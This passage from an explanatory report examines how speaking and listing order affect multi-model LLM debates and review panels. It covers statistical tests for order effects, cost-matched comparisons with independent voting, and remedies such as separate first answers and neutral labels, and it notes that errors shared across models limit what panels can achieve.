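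According to Yagubyan, the remaining variation at temperature zero probably comes from the provider's computers, which process many users' requests together. The grouping can slightly change how the computers round intermediate results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

These figures describe single judgments. In a debate, a changed message enters the prompts of later speakers. If each of the twelve messages in a debate like those of Xu and colleagues had an independent 3 percent chance of giving a different answer on a second run, about 31 percent of debates would contain at least one changed answer. Many of these changes wouldn't affect the final vote, but only rerunning the whole pipeline can show how many would change it.

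*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares an order effect with the variation that occurs when the order stays the same. It tested Jev, one of the typed decision models that Agrawal and Mamidi also tested. When the researchers repeated 493 identical comparisons of two statements, Jev picked a different winner in 1.4 percent of cases, which is the noise floor. When they reversed the two statements, the winner changed in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another, about six times the noise floor. Although these flip rates were nearly equal, Jev leaned towards the second statement in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the other.

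A model can have a very low noise floor and still not be robust. Perplexity Decider, another of the three typed decision models, changed its choice in at most 0.08 percent of cases when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated a request unchanged. But it changed its choice on 40.4 percent of the humour pairs when they reversed a claim about which of the two texts earlier readers had preferred.

A simple design measures both quantities. The experimenter runs each of two orders twice on the same questions. In a made-up example with 500 questions:

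| Comparison | Questions with different final answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model first, run 1 against run 2 | 30 | 6.0% |
| Strong model last, run 1 against run 2 | 34 | 6.8% |
| Strong model first against strong model last, average of the four pairs of runs | 60 | 12.0% |

The noise floor is 6.4 percent, the average of the first two rows. The flip rate between orders is 12 percent, so changing the order adds 5.6 percentage points. A tester who ran each order only once would have measured a flip rate of about 12 percent and could not have known that about half of it was noise.

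The two rates have to use the same definition. Yagubyan counts the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict. If one run in ten differs from it on a question, this rate is 10 percent, but two runs picked at random disagree about 18 percent of the time.

With many questions, two runs of each order are enough to estimate an average noise floor, but settling the verdict on a single question can take far more runs. In Yagubyan's main experiment, at a temperature of 1, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the verdict of all 50 with 95 percent probability on average. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 trials weren't enough.

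Noise can also reverse a ranking. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 expected rankings of one model above another, running each judge ten times. Eight held for every judge. Of the other seven, three failed because the judges disagreed with one another, two because a judge's own verdicts were unstable, and two because all the judges contradicted the expected result.

### Compare with simpler systems at the same cost

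Even the best order may perform worse than a simpler system. The experimenter should also test each model alone and a vote among the models' independent answers, to see whether discussion in any order does better.

The vote should cost as much as the discussion, and matching the number of messages does not ensure this. Suppose a question is 200 tokens long, each message is 300, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. In a debate of twelve messages, the first speaker reads only the question, the second also reads one message, and the last also reads eleven. Together they read 22,200 tokens and write 3,600, which costs as much as reading 40,200. One independent answer costs as much as reading 1,700. The same money would therefore buy 23 independent answers, almost twice the number of messages in the debate. This assumes that all the models have the same prices and that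 the provider gives no discount for repeated text.

Asking one model 23 times is a weak comparison because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that its jury experiment failed for this reason and concludes that a jury's size matters less than how often its members make the same errors. The independent vote should use the same mixture of models as the debate. When several answers come from one model, a temperature above zero allows them to differ.

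### Why the best-minus-worst gap misleads

The order gap is the difference between the best and worst scores among the orders tested, so it is never negative. It is usually above zero even when order makes no difference, because some orders will score higher than others by luck.

Suppose each of six orders answers half of all questions correctly, and each gets its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard deviation of one order's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest and lowest of six independent scores differ by 2.53 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap is 12.7 points, even though the orders are equally accurate.

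Giving every order the same questions reduces this. Suppose the system always gets 40 of 100 shared questions right, always gets another 40 wrong, and is equally likely to get each of the other 20 right or wrong. Only those 20 can create a difference between the orders. The standard deviation falls to √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.24 questions, and the expected gap falls to 5.7 points.

The gap also grows with the number of orders:

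| Equally good orders | Expected gap, separate questions | Expected gap, shared questions with 20 coin-flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 19.5 | 8.7 |

An experimenter who tests 24 orders will therefore usually report a larger gap than one who tests two, even if the systems are identical. Using four times as many questions would halve all these figures.

Some gaps are too large to be due to luck alone, such as the gaps of at least 40 points that Chen and colleagues found. If seven orders each had a 60 percent chance of being right on each of 30 independent runs, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 24 points. Luck therefore probably widened the gaps that Chen and colleagues found but didn't create them.

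A related problem arises when a developer uses the same questions to choose the best order and to measure its accuracy, because the winning score tends to be too high. If the developer tests six equally good orders on separate samples of 100 questions each, the winner scores an average of 6.3 points above its true accuracy. If all six orders answer the same 100 questions and chance decides only 20 of each order's answers, the winner scores an average of 2.8 points too high. This advantage disappears on new questions. The developer can avoid the error by choosing the order on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another.

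### Compare the orders question by question

When two orders receive the same questions, only the questions that one order gets right and the other gets wrong give evidence about which order is more accurate. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only those questions. If order made no difference, each one would be equally likely to favour either order.

In a small example, Xiang and colleagues swapped Claude and Codex on 116 tasks. Thirteen tasks passed only with Claude as the reviewer, and 5 passed only with Codex. If each of these 18 tasks were equally likely to favor either reviewer, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 9.6 percent of the time. The other 98 tasks had the same outcome in both orders, so they don't enter the calculation.

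With larger numbers, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

z = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

Here, *b* is the number of questions that only the first order gets right, and *c* is the number that only the second gets right. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

These counts matter for the largest two-name effect in Shehata and Li. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 0.37 when Claude was named first and 0.61 when GPT was named first. The published p-value matches a test for separate samples and corresponds to a z of about 3.4. In a paired test, *b* − *c* must be 24, but *b* + *c*, the number of items right in one order and wrong in the other, can't be worked out because the preprint gives only the two totals.

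| Right only with GPT first | Right only with Claude first | Items that changed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 38 | 14 | 52 | 3.3 |
| 44 | 20 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 61 | 37 | 98 | 2.4 |

The study contains 18 comparisons of two models in opposite orders, including Claude's own six. If order had no effect in any of them, 18 independent tests at the 5 percent level would have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by 18, which raises the required z to about 2.99. The gap passes only if at most 20 items were right with Claude first and wrong in the reverse order.

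The bottom row is possible but unlikely, because GPT-5.4 would have to fail with GPT first on all 37 items it solved with Claude first. The second row is roughly what we would expect if success in one order had nothing to do with success in the other. Some puzzles are probably harder than others in both orders, which would reduce the number of changes and push z above 3.3. The 24-point gap therefore probably remains significant after the correction, but only the item-by-item results can confirm this. Shehata and Li plan to release all 22,500 results when the paper is published.

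### Testing more than two orders

A permutation test can check several orders at once. If each question has six results, one from each order, the experimenter shuffles them among the orders, separately for each question, and recalculates the best-minus-worst gap. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what gaps to expect if order had no systematic effect. In the example with 20 coin-flip questions, the shuffled gaps would average about 5.7 points, so a real gap of 6 would not be unusual. Because each question keeps its own six results, differences in difficulty between questions can't be mistaken for an effect of order.

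Khan and L used a test of this kind on the 270 texts with 12 possible topics. They showed every text with its topics in the same 24 random orders, which gave about 540 results for each place the right topic could occupy. They subtracted each text's average accuracy, compared what remained across the 12 places, and repeated the calculation on 2,000 random shuffles of the results within each text. Laya's accuracy differed by 10.1 points between the best and worst places (p < 0.001).

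For a retrained version of the model, accuracy varied by only 1.4 points, and the test found no significant effect of position (p = 0.573). However, this version still gave different answers for 10.7 percent of the texts when the order changed.

Shuffling can't test the flip rate itself. If a question's six answers disagree, they will still disagree after shuffling, so every shuffle gives the same flip rate. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, describes the same problem for a measure based on the highest and lowest score in each set. Shuffling never changes those two scores, so the test returns a p-value of 1 whether or not there is a real effect.

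Running each order twice solves this problem. The experimenter can subtract the disagreement between runs of the same order from the disagreement between runs of different orders, which gives 5.6 points in the example with 500 questions. Shuffling each question's four answers among the four runs changes this difference every time, so the experimenter can compare the real difference with the shuffled ones. This test can detect an order effect even when the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out.

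Confidence intervals also need to account for the pairing. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), the researchers gave each question to a judge several times, using several prompts and two orders. To estimate how much the results depended on the choice of questions, they drew random samples of questions, keeping all the runs of each question together. Treating 16 runs of one question as 16 separate questions would make the interval far too narrow. Questions that share a source also need to be grouped. Agrawal and Mamidi grouped pairs of texts that shared a joke, article or prompt when they calculated their intervals.

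### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions depends on the size of the difference and on how many answers change between right and wrong. A good approximation is

number of questions = 7.85 × share of questions that change ÷ difference²

The 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it is real. Both the share and the difference are written as fractions, so 15 percent is 0.15.

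Xu and colleagues found an average difference of about 2.3 points between putting the strong model first and putting it last. If 15 percent of questions switch between right and wrong when the order is reversed, detecting a difference of that size requires about 2,200 questions (7.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.023²). In a typical sample of that size, about 334 questions would switch, 193 in favour of one order and 141 in favour of the other.

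| Questions that change | 10-point difference | 5-point difference | 2.3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 120 | 470 | 2,200 |
| 30% | 240 | 940 | 4,500 |

Changes that cancel out make a difference between orders harder to detect, because they add noise without adding to the difference. Some of these changes come from ordinary variation between runs. Running each order several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from this variation, but spending the same money on more questions usually helps more.

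Each of Xu and colleagues' teams answered 798 questions in both orders. If the results on 15 percent of the questions changed with the order, a test of one team would reliably detect a difference of about 3.8 points. With only the 200 questions from one benchmark, the difference would have to be about 7.7 points. Xu and colleagues could find a smaller effect, 2.3 points, because they averaged ten teams. A developer who tests one team on 798 questions and finds no significant difference can't rule out an effect of that size.

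Testing every pair of orders nearly doubles the number of questions needed, from about 2,200 to 4,000, because six orders form 15 pairs and the 5 percent significance level is divided by 15. A study can avoid this increase by choosing one main comparison before seeing any results, such as the strongest model first against last, and treating the others as exploratory.

Large studies can use a less strict correction for multiple tests. Agrawal and Mamidi ran 369 main tests and applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It also works when the tests are related, as they are when the same questions appear in many conditions.

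### What to report

A reader should be able to judge an order test from the following information:

- The exact models, prompts, settings, number of rounds and decision rule, with the dates of the runs.
- Whether the test changed naming, listing or speaking order, and whether names and labels moved with the reviewers.
- How many orders are possible, which of them the experimenter ran, and how the experimenter chose them.
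- The number of questions, and whether every order received the same ones.
- How many answers each order lost to parsing errors, time limits or votes without a majority.
- The accuracy of every order, with confidence intervals, instead of only the best and the worst.
- For the main comparison, how many questions only the first order got right and how many only the second did.
- The noise floor from repeated runs of the whole pipeline in the same order.
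- The flip rate, with its definition and the number of orders behind it.
- The accuracy of each model alone, and of an independent vote at the same cost.
- The comparison chosen in advance, the total number of comparisons, and any correction for them.
- If the test led to a choice of order, the accuracy of that order on questions that played no part in the choice.

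## What reduces order effects, and what does it cost?

The surest way to remove speaking order is to have the models answer separately and count their votes, which takes fewer model calls than a debate. The other remedies remove only part of the effect or cost more. None of these methods corrects a mistake that all the models share.

The table compares arrangements of three models. The starting point is a four-round debate like those in which Xu and colleagues found that the first speaker had an advantage.

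| Arrangement | Model calls per question | What order can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in turn, four rounds | 12 | Every message after the first |
| Same debate, with separate first answers | 12 | Every message from the second round on |
| Separate answers, majority vote | 3 | Nothing, unless position breaks ties |
| Separate answers, then one judge or synthesiser | 4 | The last model's reading of the list |
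| Debate in a random order | 12 | Any single answer |
| Debate in all six orders, then a vote | 72 | Nothing, unless position breaks ties |

Hiding the models' names or changing their personality prompts adds no calls to any of these.

### Separate first answers

In a debate where models speak in turn, only the first message is independent. A developer can instead have every model answer before seeing the others' answers. If these answers replace the first round, the number of calls stays the same. The models can also run at the same time. In the jacket debate, C would answer £75 before reading B's argument for £80. C might still switch later, but the system would have C's original answer.

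How much it helps to have models answer separately before a debate depends on how firmly they keep their first answers. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 often followed an earlier speaker when it had not yet given a verdict, but rarely changed a verdict it had given separately. For a model like this, separate first answers should remove much of the first speaker's advantage, but they should help less with a model that changes its mind easily. The drawback of a model that keeps its first answer is that it won't correct that answer when it is wrong.

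When models first answer separately, order effects return in the second round because the prompt has to list their answers in some order. The models in Ji's panel began with separate answers, but the panel's best and worst orders still differed by 8 points on the SciFact dataset.

Separate answers also let the system skip the debate when the models already agree. If they disagree on half of the questions, the average number of calls falls from 12 to 3 + 0.5 × 9, or 7.5. But if the models agree on a wrong answer, it gets no further review. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time.

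### GitHub's parallel reviewers

GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, uses parallel panels to review proposed changes to software. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), several AI reviewers examine the same change independently, and the system combines their findings into one review. GitHub offers three tiers and published these results for them:

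| Tier | Reviewers | How the system combines findings | Share of issues caught | Median cost per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | An additional AI reviewer checks them | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, across three models | An additional AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

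In October 2026, GitHub, in *Copilot code review* (2026), announced that Balanced was now the default tier.

Max costs almost seven times as much as Balanced and catches six more issues in every hundred. That comparison is rough, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million proposed changes, including some from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. The tiers also differ in several ways, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the method of combining the findings.

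Lite groups reports of the same problem and publishes a comment only if enough reviewers raised it. This protects users from one reviewer's false alarm, but it can discard a real bug that only one reviewer found. In a made-up example, four reviewers each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a certain bug. At least one finds it 76 percent of the time, but at least two find it only 35 percent of the time. A threshold of two would discard the bug in more than half of the cases where someone found it.

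The additional reviewer in the other tiers can keep a finding that only one reviewer made. It also brings back listing order, because its prompt has to present the findings in some sequence. Unlike the judges in many experiments, though, it has access to the code, so it can check a finding and has less reason to rely on where the finding appears in the list. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. The additional reviewer could look at another file, where the app already handled that case, and drop the warning.

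GitHub also tested whether a mixture of models is worth the money. It gave each arrangement a budget of $3 per review on ReviewBench, a set of 219 proposed changes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 percent of critical bugs, while the best arrangement with a single model caught 61.3 percent. The equal budget makes this a fairer test than comparing a panel of models with a single model's answer, although the figures come from GitHub, which sells the product.

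### Should the last step vote, choose or rewrite?

A panel can produce an excellent answer and still return a poor one, depending on how it turns several answers into one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev tested three ways to do this in *When Agents Disagree* (2026). Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately answered 42 tasks, including reviewing code, writing fiction and analysing policy. In one condition, three other models judged the answers in pairs and picked a winner. In another, the three original models read all the answers and voted for the best. In the third, Claude Sonnet wrote a new answer that blended the others.

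The researchers compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that judges liked the two equally.

| Last step | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges choose one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The three models vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet writes a synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges had also picked the winners in the first condition, so they were partly judging their own choices. With independent judges, that condition's lead over an even score shrank by almost two thirds. The researchers excluded a third independent judge because it returned a tie in 99.6 percent of comparisons, so the independent figures come from two models. All the scores are language models' preferences, so they don't measure how often an answer was correct.

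Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula:

quality of the result = *s* × quality of the best answer + (1 − *s*) × average quality of the answers

Here *s* measures how well the last step chooses among the panel's answers. It is 0 if the system picks at random and 1 if it always picks the best answer. Suppose a panel's answers average 70 points, the best answer to each question averages 90, and the strongest model alone averages 80. The panel beats the strongest model only if *s* is above (80 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70), or 0.5. The researchers estimated a threshold of 0.567 for their own panel from a pilot with eight tasks. They acknowledge that they assumed the panel's score rises in a straight line with *s*.

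The formula also shows how much a position bias lowers the score. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on a fifth of the questions and finds the best answer on the rest. If the listing order is random, *s* is 0.8 and the result averages 86 points instead of 90. Maryanskyy and colleagues randomised the order of the answers in each comparison, which prevents any model from benefiting systematically but doesn't recover the four points.

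Their vote differs from the one in the jacket example, which only counts answers. To vote for the best of three essays, each voter must read them in some order, and it may also favour its own.

The researchers think the synthesis did badly because blending dilutes the best answer. Another possible reason is that Claude Sonnet is smaller than Claude Opus, so this condition resembles a chain that ends with a weaker model. The experiment used one synthesiser and one round, and a stronger synthesiser might do better.

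The more successful method was also the most expensive. If each of three judges compares all three pairs of answers, judging takes nine calls and the total is 12, as many as a four-round debate. The vote takes six calls and the synthesis four. When the much smaller Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 in the panel, the relative cost fell from 2.5 to 1 and the win rate with independent judges rose from 0.611 to 0.726. The researchers had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory.

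Adding a reviewer after the synthesis helps only if the reviewer checks the evidence. In a case from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), several medical agents discussed whether a study supported using ultrasound before doctors insert a tube into a neck vein. The synthesized answer was yes, based on a subgroup of patients. A radiology agent then agreed and repeated the same point, so the extra call did not correct the error. Most patients in the study had shown no benefit, and the right answer was "maybe".

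### Hiding the reviewers' names

A developer can replace "Claude" and "GPT" with the same neutral label with almost no effort. In prompts like Shehata and Li's, where the reviewers contribute only their names, swapping the two reviewers would then leave the text unchanged, so naming order could not affect the answer. The prompt would still contain the claim that the reviewers agree on a wrong code, which could mislead the answering model.

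Hiding others' identities might sometimes make a model follow them more. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models that had to answer immediately were more likely to follow a wrong majority when it was unidentified than when it came from a different group. The study used group identities rather than company names, so it suggests only that anonymous sources don't always have little influence.

Removing a reviewer's name can also remove useful information about its accuracy. In the earlier example with one strong and two weak reviewers, putting the strong one first worked better when the others took its reliability into account than when they treated all three as equals. A developer could avoid both problems by replacing the name with the reviewer's measured accuracy on similar questions.

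Neutral labels need shuffling too, since a model can favour one label, as Clef Flash did in Agrawal and Mamidi's tests. The reader's own earlier answer may also need a neutral label, since Maryanskyy and colleagues cite research in which models tended to agree with their own previous outputs. Changing labels doesn't change text position, which mattered in Zhang and colleagues' debates even though no names distinguished the agents.

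### Random and averaged orders

Randomizing the order of the models for each question requires no extra model calls. Over many questions, each model goes first about equally often, so no model has a systematic advantage from its position.

Randomising the order does not make individual answers more reliable. One customer who asks the jacket question might receive £75 because A spoke first, and the next might receive £80 because B did. By the earlier estimate, at least 9.5 percent of final answers in Xu and colleagues' debates changed with the order, and randomising would leave those answers to chance. The system could instead derive the order from the text of the question, so that the same question always gets the same order. This makes the answer easier to reproduce, but the answer still depends on an arbitrary choice.

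Randomising also loses a little accuracy when a developer has good evidence that one order is better. Choosing at random between the two orders that Xu and colleagues tested should give an average accuracy of about 67.6 percent, compared with 68.8 percent when the strong model always goes first. If the developer has no such evidence, randomising avoids the risk of always using the worse order.

Averaging means running several orders on the same question and taking a vote among their results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which single order was picked. In the example of reviewers P, Q and R, each mistake appeared in only two of the six orders, so a vote across all six would judge all ten drafts correctly, using 18 calls per draft. A vote among three separate verdicts does equally well with three calls. The extra calls are worthwhile only if discussion adds something that separate verdicts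 lack.

For a four-round debate among three models, running all six orders takes 72 calls. Running three rotations, in which each model goes first once, takes 36. Another option is to run two orders and add a third only when their answers differ. At a flip rate of 12 percent, this averages 24 + 0.12 × 12 calls, or about 25. However, it can miss an order effect when the first two orders agree on an answer that the others would not produce.

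Averaging over orders takes far fewer calls when the reviews are already finished. A judge can read the same three reviews in all six orders with six calls, for a total of nine including the calls that produced the reviews. This works when the judge picks a winner or gives a verdict. A synthesiser writes a different text each time, so the system needs another step to choose among its versions.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

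Xu and colleagues tried to help the strong model while leaving it in last place. They added a personality description and matching instructions to some agents' prompts to make them more or less agreeable, without changing the number of calls. The table shows the effects in percentage points, relative to the same order without personality prompts. Subtracting the published averages gives the figures in the last row.

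| Change to the prompts | Strong model's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong model more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak models less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak models more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Making only the strong model less agreeable gave the best accuracy. Making the weak models more agreeable as well increased the strong model's influence further, but raised accuracy only about half as much. Xu and colleagues suggest that the strong model has to resist bad arguments while the weak models still contribute good ones. The difference between these two versions is small, but the fourth row is consistent with it, since more agreeable weak models increased the strong model's influence and left accuracy unchanged.

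The prompt recovered about 70 percent of the accuracy that the team lost when its strong model went last, and 45 percent of the lost influence. Moving the strong model first recovers all of both, and neither change adds cost. The prompt is therefore most useful when the order has to stay fixed, for example because a developer wants cheap models to work on a problem before an expensive one does.

The developer also has to know which model is stronger, because giving the less agreeable prompt to the weak models cut accuracy by 2.42 points. Xu and colleagues also varied the strong model's extraversion, which covers how assertively and expressively it presents its views. Accuracy fell by 2.21 points when the strong model was more extraverted and by 2.53 points when it was less so. An agreeableness prompt without detailed instructions broadly reproduced the direction of the main results, but the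 researchers tried it with only one pair of models.

These experiments didn't test whether a less agreeable model also gains influence when it goes first. If it does, the difference in accuracy between the two orders could be as large as before. The results show that the prompt partly makes up for a bad position, but not that it makes the system less sensitive to order.

### A stable panel can be wrong

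Removing order effects makes a panel consistent, but whether it also makes the panel more accurate depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies of model B answer the jacket question separately and all return the same wrong answer, £80. The vote is also £80 whichever copy runs first, so the order gap and the flip rate are both zero.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) measured shared mistakes in panels of up to eight models from different families. The models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study compared their judgments with those of the human reviewers at each stage: independent review, the response to the reviewers, discussion, and the final decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews.

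Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did, but eight models combined scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Together, they also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that humans had raised. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers. The models made these mistakes while reviewing separately, so speaking order could not have caused them.

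Discussion didn't remove the shared errors either. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings. A developer who judged the panel by its agreement would have seen an improvement that a comparison with the human ratings didn't show.

Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. This doesn't contradict the gain from less agreeable prompts in the debates of Xu and colleagues, because there the developer knew which model was stronger and therefore which one should resist. When reviewers have similar ability and blind spots, resisting the others leaves each model with the mistake it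 began with.

A standard formula shows why adding reviewers helps so little when their errors overlap:

effective number of reviewers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here, *n* is the number of equally reliable reviewers whose scores the system averages, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.44, nine reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones (9 ÷ 4.52), and adding reviewers cannot raise this number above 2.3. Real panels can be this correlated. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that amounted to about two independent votes.

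Choosing models from different companies is therefore a limited remedy. Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and providers differed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a paediatric example in which panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. GitHub's gain from combining two models shows that some mixtures help, so a developer has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the specific task.

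The results on conference papers are also limited because they rely on human judgments, which are an imperfect standard. In one trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 203 human reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors. The main count of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed.

Newsroom America reports another comparison from the study, in which nine models acting as area chairs unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8 percent when they read human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had them when it made its decisions. It still shows that unanimity among the models guarantees little. For one rejected paper, all nine models recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection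 after reading the human reviews.
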